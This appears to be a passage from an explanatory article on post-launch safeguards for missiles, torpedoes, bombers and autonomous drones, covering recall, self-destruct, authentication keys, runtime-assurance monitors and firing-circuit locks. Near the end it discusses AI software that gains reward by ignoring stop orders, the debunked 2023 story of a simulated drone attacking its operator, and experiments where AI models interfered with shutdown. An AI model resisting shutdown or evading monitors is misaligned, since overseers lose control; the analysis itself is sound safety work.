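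Repeating the order helps if the failures are temporary. With two independent attempts, only 0.04 per cent of the weapons would miss both, and the chance that all 100 stop would rise to 96 per cent. But if half of the failures come from dead receivers, 1 per cent of the weapons can never receive the order. The chance that all 100 stop then cannot exceed 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, however often the commanders repeat it.

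Failures may also be shared. If the same jammer or software bug affects every weapon, all 100 might respond to 98 recalls out of 100 and none to the other two. An average of two weapons still fail per recall, but in the worst case the entire force fails to stop. Testing the weapons one at a time could give the same 98 per cent success rate whether failures are shared or independent.

After the recall, commanders might receive 98 acknowledgements and hear nothing from two weapons. Each silent weapon may have crashed, stopped with a broken transmitter, or carried on searching. An expiring permission is most useful for these two. If expiry fails in one weapon in 1,000, independently of the radio, the chance that all 100 eventually stop rises from 13 to 99.8 per cent. That independence is doubtful, because a computer fault could stop a weapon from acting on either the recall or the expiry.

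### Keys and captured weapons

If all 100 weapons share one authentication key, an enemy who extracts it from a single dud can forge orders to the other 99.

If each weapon has its own key, capturing one weapon exposes only that weapon's key, but commanders then have to send 100 separate orders to stop 100 weapons. With the 20-millisecond messages of the newer American range system, that would take two seconds, which would be fast enough for most recalls but might be too slow in the last seconds of a dive.

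With digital signatures, one order can stop the whole group, and capturing a weapon does not let the enemy forge orders. The command post signs each order with a private key that never leaves it, and each weapon carries only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. Signatures make messages longer, which gives a jammer more to disrupt. Each weapon must also still carry its frequency-hopping secrets, so capturing one may help the enemy jam the others. Changing those secrets for every mission limits this risk.

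A weapon can erase its keys if somebody opens it, but a dud with a flat battery may be unable to. A crew can also load the wrong key by accident, and the weapon will then reject every genuine order. A weapon that attacks unless ordered to stop would attack as planned, and nobody would discover the mistake until they tried to abort. If the weapon instead needs its permission renewed, the mistake would show at the first missed renewal. Crews can catch the error before launch by sending a test order and checking that the weapon accepts it.

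The people and computers that hold the private key are a more valuable target than any one weapon, because an intruder who could sign a general stop order could halt a whole force at the start of a battle. Requiring two officers to sign every order would make that harder, but it would also delay genuine aborts. Commanders could instead let one officer stop a weapon and require two to renew its permission, on the view that an unwanted attack is usually worse than a missed one. They could also make each key valid for only one mission, so that a stolen key could not stop weapons on other missions.

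The software that reads the orders can have flaws too, and it has to process signals from anyone who transmits on the right frequency. The Range Commanders Council bans hidden features and "backdoor" capabilities in termination software and requires independent checks of the code. A weapon's designers could also build the abort channel to accept an order to stop, with no code for choosing a new target or restarting an attack. An intruder could then use that channel only to end the mission. But a crew that aborted because of the bus could not send the same drone back to the radar after the bus had left.

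## Recall and self-destruction in missiles, torpedoes and bombers

In 1958 the US Air Force had to decide what its nuclear bombers should do if they received no radio message. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew them, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. According to a history from Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft loaded and ready to take off at any moment. The bombers would have to take off as soon as a warning came, even though it might be false.

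### Bombers that needed a second order

The Air Force chose to launch its bombers before the decision to attack, under a procedure it called "Fail Safe". The top-secret *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, since released by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the plan. Crews would fly towards their targets, but each would turn for home at a given point on its route unless it had received a "go" word. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the point varied with every mission, and a crew that received a coded order to continue still had to check it with its base.

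President Eisenhower approved the system in 1958 under the name Positive Control. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the bombers as circling at their "failsafe" locations until they received orders to attack or return. In the Air Force paper, they return if they receive no order. The difference matters if a bomber's radio fails, although a circling bomber would eventually have to leave as its fuel ran low.

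Positive Control was an early form of renewed permission: bombers needed a single renewal, the "go" word, to continue. A crew that heard nothing turned back, because over the Arctic it could not tell whether headquarters had cancelled the attack, lost its transmitter or never sent anything. In tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. At that rate, about five of every 100 bombers sent out after a real attack would have turned back by mistake.

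Under stop-on-command, where bombers continue unless recalled, about five out of 100 with the same radios would have flown on to the Soviet Union after a false alarm. Avoiding that was well worth losing a twentieth of the force in a real war.

Many more bombers could have turned back in a war than in the tests, because nobody was attacking the radios during the tests. An enemy who destroyed or jammed enough transmitters could have sent most of the force home. The system also relied on trained crews who could check an order, and on flights long enough to leave time for a decision.

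Launching nuclear-armed bombers was dangerous even if they could be recalled, although the chief of staff claimed that the Air Force could do so "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". In 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs were in the "safe" position, but the crash still set off mechanical actions inside them, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). A mass take-off could also have alarmed the Soviet Union, because its radar operators could not know that the bombers would turn back.

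### Missiles that nobody can call back

The same Air Force paper warned against launching missiles on an uncertain alert, since nobody could turn them back. A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only a few minutes and then coasts through space for most of its flight. It has no wings or fuel for a return flight, so the only ways to stop it after launch are to destroy it or disarm its warhead.

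Test missiles carry command-destruct charges, but by public accounts the United States has never fitted them to its deployed nuclear missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who reports that Strategic Air Command (SAC) refused to install them because the Soviets might detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, also feared that an insider could use a recall or self-destruct mechanism to "dud" the weapons.

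Even a small chance of losing hundreds of missiles at once could outweigh the benefit of stopping a rare accidental launch. The same concern applies to drones, where a stolen key could halt a whole force.

### Frankel's destruct code

The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that good design could reduce this danger enough. He noted that in a 1971 agreement the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to try to "render harmless or destroy" any of its weapons launched by accident or without authorization. Almost twenty years later, he could find no official American study of how to do so in flight.

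His system had five tasks:

1. Satellites or sensors near the silo detect the launch.
2. The alert goes to a control centre.
3. Somebody with the authority to order a launch decides whether this one was authorized.
4. If it was not, the centre sends a destruct code to the missile through a satellite.
5. The centre tells the threatened country where the missile is and when it will explode.

Frankel calculated that a satellite 42,000 kilometres away would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts. His estimate allowed for 50 different codes, each repeated six times within ten minutes, but not for jamming. That omission is less serious than it would be for a drone's abort link, because the country in the missile's path would want the order to get through.

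The missile would have to explode where the target country could see it. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper and simpler, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore considered a conventional explosion visible on radar, or a very small nuclear one in space, which X-ray detectors could confirm. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean and climb so that it was easier to observe.

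The obvious objection is that an enemy could use the code to destroy missiles in an authorized attack. Frankel answered separately for guessing and stealing. Each code would be a random string of 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile accepts only *n* attempts and there are *N* possible codes, the chance of guessing correctly is

*n*/*N*.

With 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the code is about one in 43 million for each missile. The limit has a drawback that Frankel does not discuss. Someone who launched a missile without authority could use up the attempts by sending false codes, and the missile would then reject the real one.

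He worried more about theft of the codes, and proposed changing them regularly, storing them at separate sites and splitting each one so that no single site held all of it. But he accepted that no general principle could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk".

Frankel's last defence was a "disable code". Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre could send this second code to switch off the destruct receiver permanently, making a stolen destruct code useless. The reply is convincing for a planned attack, but a surprise enemy attack might destroy the centre before it could send the disable code. The missiles would then be vulnerable if the enemy had also stolen the destruct codes.

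Anyone who stole the disable code could launch a missile and then prevent its destruction. Frankel suggested keeping disable codes high in the chain of command even if commanders lower down received authority to launch.

### Would a destruct button make launches more likely?

The United States might have launched some missiles on warning of an attack, before the attack landed. Frankel estimated that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. He also noted the objection that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles and threatening not to destroy them. A leader who counts on being able to stop an attack later may be more willing to start it, and a failed destruct signal would then be catastrophic.

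Another view is that safeguards should act before launch. The Arms Control Association describes redundant American safeguards that make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one, and quotes the Pentagon's principle of "surety over speed". Such safeguards also avoid the need to identify an unauthorized launch within minutes. But they cannot stop a missile that has left its silo, which is why Frankel wanted a second layer of protection. When he wrote, many naval nuclear weapons lacked even the electronic locks that other American weapons had. Retired submarine commanders told him they disliked both locks and destruct systems, though some preferred a destruct system to a lock that could stop them from firing.

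In 2001, former senator Sam Nunn again proposed self-destruct devices for nuclear missiles, as a cheaper and more effective protection against unauthorized launches than missile defence (Cole 2001). The US Navy has also sought an automatic destruct system for submarine-launched missiles. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* lists GPS jamming among the difficulties. But a system that destroys a missile when it leaves its planned course would not solve Frankel's problem, because an unauthorized missile may stay on the course set by its guidance system.

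### A Danish missile and a key in a safe

On 6 September 1982, an officer on the Danish frigate *Peder Skram* was checking the control system of its Harpoon anti-ship missiles when one launched by accident. It flew 34 kilometres and exploded among holiday cottages at Lumsås, destroying four and damaging about 130 others, but hurting nobody. Balsved writes in *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* that the crew could only wait to find out where the missile landed.

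According to the manuals, the missile could not launch without a special key, which was locked in the captain's safe at the time. A similar launch had happened on the American destroyer *Coontz* in July 1981, and the manufacturer had warned the US Navy that departing from the written procedure could cause one. The Danish navy had not heard about it. A Danish court of inquiry blamed the officer, who admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights. The manufacturer later paid Denmark an amount equal to the compensation for the cottages.

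Balsved gives the flight time as four minutes, although a Harpoon at its usual speed covers 34 kilometres in about two. Even two minutes might have been enough for a destruct command if the ship had been able to send one.

Denmark had another Harpoon problem in 2024, when a missile's booster became active during a test on the frigate *Niels Juel* and the crew could not switch it off, according to AP's *Denmark says a navy missile with a tech error might launch unintentionally*. The military said the warhead would not explode. A self-destruct device designed for flight might have been dangerous, because the missile was still on the ship.

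### A safeguard fitted for exercises only

On 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese corvette in harbour gave the command to fire two Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missiles. The crew was preparing for an exercise, but a superior had put two missiles into combat mode and left the petty officer alone at the controls. A simulation device, which prevents a real launch during training, stopped one missile. The other flew 40 nautical miles and hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three others. According to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the crew had connected four missiles to the firing system but had only two simulation devices.

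The missile had no self-destruct system, although one could have been fitted, so nobody could destroy it in flight. According to the Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016), Taiwan's defence ministry said that the navy installs the system only for formal exercises and that the planned event counted as a "test of training results". The ministry added that the warhead did not explode because the fishing boat was too light and weak to set it off. That probably saved lives, although the makers had designed the fuze for use against warships and did not intend it to spare small boats.

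### India's missile in Pakistan

India accidentally launched a cruise missile on 9 March 2022, and it came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged a wall but injured nobody, and India later dismissed three officers for not following procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024) reports that the Indian Air Force said in court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box.

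Pakistan's government asked in a Press Information Department statement whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. Frank O'Donnell argued in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* that there had been enough time to order self-destruction in the first minute. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) finds that the BrahMos does not appear to have such a mechanism. The National Interest's *Lucky Break* agrees, and adds that India's nuclear-capable missiles reportedly do have one.

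Pakistan tracked the missile for three minutes and two seconds before it crossed the border, so a command-destruct system would have had at least that long to work. The loitering-munition abort described earlier needed only 11 seconds. The harder part would have been for the crew to recognise what had happened and for someone with authority to act.

In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary recommends another safeguard, which is to aim missiles by default at a place where they would do no damage if launched without new target data. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean by default, and India and Pakistan could use empty desert. This needs no radio link or explosive charge, but it fails if a crew loads real coordinates for an exercise, as some reports suggest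 the Indian crew did.

India also waited two days before publicly acknowledging the launch, and reportedly did not use its military hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan put bases on high alert. India would have needed to call even if it had destroyed the missile, since Pakistani radar operators might have seen the launch and mistaken the explosion for something else.

### Missing over Estonia

A Spanish Eurofighter on a NATO exercise accidentally fired an AMRAAM air-to-air missile over Estonia on 7 August 2018. The missile had a self-destruct function, but officials thought it might have hit the ground without exploding, according to RFE/RL's *Estonia Searching For Missile Accidentally Fired During NATO Air Exercise* (2018). Estonian investigators blamed the pilot for breaking safety rules. They had not found the missile when the inquiry ended, according to Estonian World's *Estonia concludes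 the investigation to the accidental air-to-air missile firing*.

The failed search does not show whether the device worked, because an explosion at altitude would have scattered small pieces over a wide area, and an intact missile could have buried itself in a forest or bog. The Eurofighter normally requires several steps before firing, but its visual mode for close combat can skip some of them, according to CSIS's *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise*.

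### Interceptors that miss

Air-defence missiles need self-destruct devices even when they are launched deliberately, because any interceptor that misses its target falls back to earth. If its warhead explodes high in the air, fragments fall instead of a live missile. The fragments can still injure people, but they usually spread over a wider area and hit with much less force than a warhead exploding on the ground.

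On 15 November 2022, an explosion killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów, about six kilometres from Ukraine. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, Polish investigators concluded that Ukraine had launched two S-300 missiles at an incoming Russian one. One hit its target and the other flew into Poland, where its self-destruct mechanism failed to activate for reasons the investigators did not know. A senior Polish presidential aide had given the same explanation two days after the explosion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish official* (2022).

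Amru reports in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended* that Ukraine denies the missile was its own and that Polish prosecutors suspended the case because Ukraine was not cooperating. Without launch records or a full account of the missile's age and condition, it is impossible to tell whether the self-destruct device itself failed or never received power or a trigger.

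The missile that hit the Ukrainian town of Kostiantynivka in September 2023 is harder to classify as a self-destruct failure, because it may have hit the ground before any self-destruct timer ran out. Ukraine blamed a Russian S-300, but the New York Times found fragments consistent with a missile from a Buk, an air-defence system that both armies use, and concluded that a stray Ukrainian one was the likely cause. The missile may have malfunctioned and crashed with fuel still in its motor, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kostiantynivka attack likely caused by defective Ukrainian Buk missile* (2023).

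An early report about Poland's other stray missile was wrong about who had fired it and whether it had exploded. The missile hit a house in Wyryki when Russian drones crossed the border in September 2025. The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025) cited a Polish report that a guidance fault had sent a Polish missile astray and that its fuze safety devices had prevented an explosion. Prosecutors later established that a Dutch F-35 had fired the missile, an AIM-9X, and that its warhead had exploded. Nobody was hurt, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

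The prosecutors have not disclosed whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) cites an earlier report that the missile turned towards the ground almost immediately after launch because of a technical fault. If so, a self-destruct timer set for the missile's normal flight would have been unlikely to destroy it before it hit the ground.

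We cannot tell from these cases how often self-destruct devices fail, because a missile that misses and destroys itself is rarely reported, while one that lands on a house almost always is. Suppose an army fires 1,000 interceptors and 300 miss. If self-destruction works in 98 per cent of the misses, six live missiles come down, and those six may be the only ones the public hears about.

### Torpedoes that came back

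A torpedo with a jammed rudder can run in a circle and return to the ship that fired it. In March 1942 the British cruiser *Trinidad* hit itself with a torpedo in the Arctic. The American submarine *Tang* sank in October 1944 after its last torpedo curved round and struck it, killing 78 of the crew. Another American submarine, the *Tullibee*, probably had the same kind of accident earlier that year, judging by its sole survivor's account.

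Engineers responded with anti-circular-run devices. A gyroscope measures how far the torpedo has turned from its intended course, and if the turn is too large, the device stops the motor or keeps the warhead from firing. A torpedo travelling at 15 metres per second in a circle 200 metres across returns to its starting point after about 42 seconds. A limit of 180 degrees stops it after about 21 seconds, when it is farthest from the firing point.

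The device needs no radio, operator or accurate position. It suits a torpedo that is meant to run straight, but a homing torpedo may need to turn round to attack a target it has missed, and a strict limit on turning would stop such valid attacks. Designers can instead keep the warhead safe until the torpedo has travelled a minimum distance, or create an exclusion zone around the firing ship. The zone is harder to enforce because the ship moves after firing and the torpedo may not track its own position accurately.

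Many modern heavy torpedoes also trail a thin wire that lets the crew steer them or shut them down. If the wire breaks, the torpedo can continue the attack using its own sonar. The crew can then no longer stop it, but its built-in limits still apply.

### Steering a weapon away

Controllers can now redirect some missiles in flight. The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile has had a two-way satellite link since the Block IV version entered service in 2004, which lets controllers send it to another target or make it circle while they decide. A flight of 1,600 kilometres takes nearly two hours, which gives them far more time to reconsider than the BrahMos's seven minutes. But the Tomahawk cannot land, so controllers who cancel an attack still need somewhere safe for it to crash.

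Crews who fire laser-guided missiles, such as the Hellfire, can divert them more simply. The missile steers towards the spot where a laser beam hits the target, so the crew can move the beam to empty ground. They have to keep guiding the missile until it crashes, because if they switch the laser off, it keeps flying without guidance and may land anywhere near its previous path.

There is also a point after which the missile can no longer turn far enough. If it can accelerate sideways at *a*, moving its point of impact by a distance *s* takes at least

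*t* = √(2*s*/*a*).

A missile turning at five times the acceleration due to gravity takes about 2.9 seconds to move its impact point 200 metres. If the crew needs three seconds to see a child and react, it has to start reacting to what it sees almost six seconds before impact. This estimate is optimistic, because a real missile takes time to respond when the laser moves.

Loitering munitions can turn away from a target and keep flying. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" that lets an operator abandon an attack and choose another target, similar to the Harop's abort. If the operator has only made a temporary mistake, this is better than crashing the munition in a field. Makers show successful wave-offs in demonstrations, but neither they nor armies routinely publish how often crews use them in combat or how often they fail.

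### Absent, failed or successful

| Case | Safeguard after launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Harpoon, 1982 | None the crew could use | Absent |
| Taiwanese missile that hit a boat, 2016 | Self-destruct not installed | Absent |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Apparently none | Absent |
| *Tang*'s torpedo, 1944 | No effective protection against circling | Absent |
| S-300 at Przewodów, 2022 | Self-destruct | Failed, according to Polish investigators |
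| AMRAAM over Estonia, 2018 | Self-destruct | Unknown |
| Kostiantynivka, 2023, and Wyryki, 2025 | Not established | Unknown |
| Bombers under Positive Control | Return without a "go" order | Successful as far as is known |
| *Challenger*'s boosters, 1986 | Radio-controlled destruct | Successful |

The *Challenger* case comes from Frankel, who notes that a range safety officer destroyed the space shuttle's boosters by radio after the explosion on board. The evidence for Positive Control is weaker than its place in the table suggests, because the Air Force's 95 per cent figure measured how reliably crews received the order to continue, and no real nuclear alert tested whether all of them would turn back without it. Taiwan's simulation device is not in the table because it stopped the other missile before launch.

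In three of the four cases without a safeguard, the crew was testing, inspecting or preparing a weapon and did not intend to fire it. Taiwan had a self-destruct system for this missile but used it only in formal exercises. The navy expects to launch missiles in those exercises and has time to clear the area, whereas the fishing boat had no warning of this launch.

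## Safeguards that do not depend on the mission software

A search timer, a geofence and an abort rule may each need only a few lines of code, and they are easiest to add to the program that finds and pursues targets, which already has the time, the drone's position and control of the warhead. But a single fault in that program can then both cause an unwanted attack and disable the limit that should have prevented it. For example, a bug in the target search could overwrite the geofence's corner points in memory.

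Engineers can keep the limits independent of the mission software by running them on separate hardware that can override it, as NASA did with its Safeguard geofence.

### A monitor that can take over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the general method, runtime assurance. A common form, the Simplex architecture, has four parts. A complex controller carries out the mission. A monitor checks its commands against the state of the vehicle. A simple fallback controller performs one or a few actions, such as stopping or circling. A switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the vehicle.

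The complex controller can be a person, a neural network or any other software, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how it works. Engineers can therefore improve the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

One decision cycle, which a computer may repeat many times a second, goes like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
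2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state one step later if it follows that command.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates the fallback until the vehicle reaches a state that engineers know to be safe.
4. If the simulated escape succeeds without breaking any limit, the switch lets the command through.
5. If it doesn't, the fallback takes over immediately.

Step 3 is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits and still be doomed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor must guarantee that from every state it permits, the fallback can still reach safety. For a car with braking deceleration *a*, speed *v* and distance *d* to the wall, this means

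*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves two metres between checks. At 28 metres from the wall, the monitor lets the car continue because it will still have 26 metres left at the next check. At 26 metres, waiting for the next check would leave only 24, so the fallback brakes immediately and the car stops one metre from the wall.

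The guarantee carries over from each cycle to the next because either the next state also allows an escape, or the fallback starts from the current state, which does. The fallback doesn't have to find a new escape every cycle, as long as the system keeps the last one that passed the check.

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop, but it can circle inside its fence. This is safe only while its fuel lasts, so the monitor must also keep enough in reserve to reach a landing or crash site. In a dive, circling may no longer be possible. If a drone flying at 50 metres per second needs three seconds to pull out, it cannot avoid the target in the last 150 metres. The monitor must intervene before then or use a different fallback, such as disabling the warhead.

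Wind or damage can make the simulation's model of the vehicle wrong. The monitor can allow for this by simulating a range of outcomes and intervening if any of them breaks a limit, but it will then interrupt more missions that would have gone well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce these unnecessary interruptions by choosing between several fallbacks according to the situation. Their design for mobile robots remained safe when they injected faults, and it kept a controller trained by imitation within safe limits.

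Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. It can resume as soon as the danger has passed, or the system can wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting for approval seems better for a weapon that has just tried to attack outside its limits, since whatever caused the attempt may still be present.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio for the third time, the aircraft automatically rolled level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

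The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the path of a possible recovery with a stored terrain map and takes over at the last moment when that recovery would still work. On the F-16 it uses only one manoeuvre, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as a roll to wings level and a pull at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training.

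Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when an intervention would feel premature, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers then set a limit of 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. Pilots can still override a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

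The flight tests produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The official count, in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved in service since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm repeated the company's figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force page is undated, so its count may be older.

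This is good evidence that a simple monitor can overrule a highly trained pilot at the right moment. The count leaves out any crashes the system should have prevented but didn't, so it does not give a failure rate. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this kind, but gives no data for that figure.

Auto GCAS must not act if a system it relies on has failed, since a bad navigation reading could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Doing nothing is reasonable when a pilot is flying, but the same rule would be wrong for an autonomous weapon, which has no pilot. If the weapon's monitor fails, the weapon should not be able to attack.

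### Why a hillside is easier than a wrongful attack

Auto GCAS solves a relatively easy problem. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and no one tries to disguise it. Predicting a collision is also a matter of geometry, and pulling up is almost always better than hitting the ground.

Geometry alone cannot show whether an attack is wrongful. A lorry may carry ammunition in the morning and wounded soldiers in the afternoon, and two lawyers with all the facts may still disagree about whether it is a lawful target. To judge whether an attack is wrongful, a monitor would need sensors and software at least as capable as the target classifier, the part of the mission software that decides what an object is. The monitor would then be just as hard to verify. A monitor and a classifier trained on similar pictures would probably also make many of the same mistakes.

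A simple monitor can still limit the damage without information about how the classifier works. It can block weapon release outside a geofence, after a deadline, without a current permission, or after the first attack. But even a perfect monitor of place and time would not reduce the classifier's errors inside the geofence and before the deadline. If the drone in the earlier model searched entirely within those limits, it would still have a 63 per cent chance of wrongly identifying at least one civilian vehicle in half an hour.

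Crude checks on the target are also possible. A ship's defensive gun could be blocked from firing at anything flying slower than 600 kilometres per hour, which would protect helicopters and light aircraft without having to recognise them. It would not protect airliners, and it would let slow attack drones through.

Even simple limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground beside a geofence may pull up across the boundary. An armed drone could do the same if the monitor kept its warhead locked until the drone was back inside the geofence.

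### Locks in the firing circuit

A monitor on a separate computer usually still relies on software, but the last barrier before an explosion can be physical. A safe-and-arm device blocks the path from the detonator to the main charge until the munition has been through the conditions of a real launch, such as acceleration or spin. The locks in a Gator mine and the sliding detonator in an M85 bomblet serve this purpose.

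Such devices protect the people who store, carry and launch the munition. They cannot distinguish a wanted attack from an unwanted one, because a drone that has been flying for three hours has already met every condition for a real launch. An autonomous weapon therefore needs another lock that the monitor controls, such as a switch in the firing circuit that closes only while the monitor supplies it with current. If the monitor failed or a wire broke, the warhead could not fire. Switch contacts can weld shut, so two switches of different types in series would be safer.

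A loitering munition that can abandon a dive also needs a lock that can return to a safe state after arming. An electronic lock can do this by draining the capacitor that stores the firing energy, but a mechanical lock may be unable to return to safe once it has armed.

Nuclear weapons use physical locks much more extensively. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) traces them back to "separables", early weapons whose crews kept the nuclear core outside the bomb until they needed it. Later weapons had switches that interrupted the firing lines. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American nuclear weapons, 25 of these switches operated by accident between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error.

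In modern American warheads, a barrier keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts essential for detonation, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Energy can pass the barrier only through strong links, which are switches that respond to one particular pattern of long and short pulses and lock if they receive any other. Lightning or a short circuit can easily produce a voltage but is very unlikely to produce the right pattern. A random sequence of 24 long or short pulses would match a given pattern about once in 17 million attempts.

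Each firing system has two strong links, normally with different patterns, so a flaw in one should leave the other working. One needs a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter and the weapon cannot store. The other needs a signal showing that the weapon is following its expected trajectory.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links. Designers therefore add weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail at lower temperatures. The weak links sit close to the strong links where possible, so that both are exposed to the same heat. The weak links fail first, and the firing circuit can no longer work.

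The department requires the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a million per credible accident. Showing this by tests alone would take about three million trials. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, explains that passive safety features allow engineers to make such a claim with only limited testing. A part that works by melting, for example, doesn't need a working sensor or a correct decision. The claim still depends on engineers having foreseen the kinds of accident that can happen.

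An autonomous weapon could have its own version of the human-intent link. Each permission to attack would contain a pattern that the weapon does not store. The receiver would pass this pattern directly to the lock, bypassing the mission computer, because a fault or an intruder could cause the computer to save and reuse it. Weak links would protect a conventional warhead less, because its explosive can still burn or explode in a fire after the firing circuit has failed.

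### Software that learns, and a drone that never rebelled

AI agents made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight test flights of the X-62, a modified F-16, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes another programme, in which a pilot sits in the cockpit to monitor the agent. A loitering munition cannot have this safeguard because it has no room for a pilot.

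In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Engineers can enforce a limit by subtracting points when the software breaks it, or by using a monitor to block the forbidden action. If they only subtract points, the software can still score higher by breaking the limit. For example, if destroying a target earns 100 points and ignoring an order to stop loses 30, the software scores higher on average by ignoring the order whenever the chance of success is above 30 per cent. A monitor prevents this, but it has to stay in place after training, since the software may never have learned to respect the limit without it.

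In 2023 a story about this problem spread around the world, but the events in it never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone. Its task was to destroy air-defence missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. According to PolitiFact's summary of his account, the drone responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. After further training taught it not to, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

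On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone added the correction to its report. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The thought experiment is still useful to designers, but it assumes that the drone can attack without a signal from its operator. If the warhead lock required new permission for each attack, the drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower, because it could not attack again.

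In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but this does not show that the software in any fielded weapon would do the same. A lock outside the mission software works even if that software has crashed, learned the wrong behaviour or been taken over by an intruder, provided the software cannot alter the lock.

### Updates and tampering

Armies need to update weapon software quickly because enemies keep changing their jamming and decoys. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. After any change, further tests must confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithm or set of targets changes substantially, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military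 need is urgent.

A separate monitor makes frequent updates less risky, because engineers can change the target search without touching the limits. They still have to check that the monitor's assumptions hold. If new flight software raises a drone's speed from 50 to 70 metres per second, its turning radius at a 30-degree bank grows from 441 to 865 metres. The unchanged monitor would then start the turn too late.

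The monitor should be harder to update than the mission software. It could accept new code only if the code has a valid digital signature and is loaded by cable on the ground. It should also reject older versions, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine release with a known flaw. These measures would not stop an enemy who captures the drone and has time to replace the monitor and the lock.

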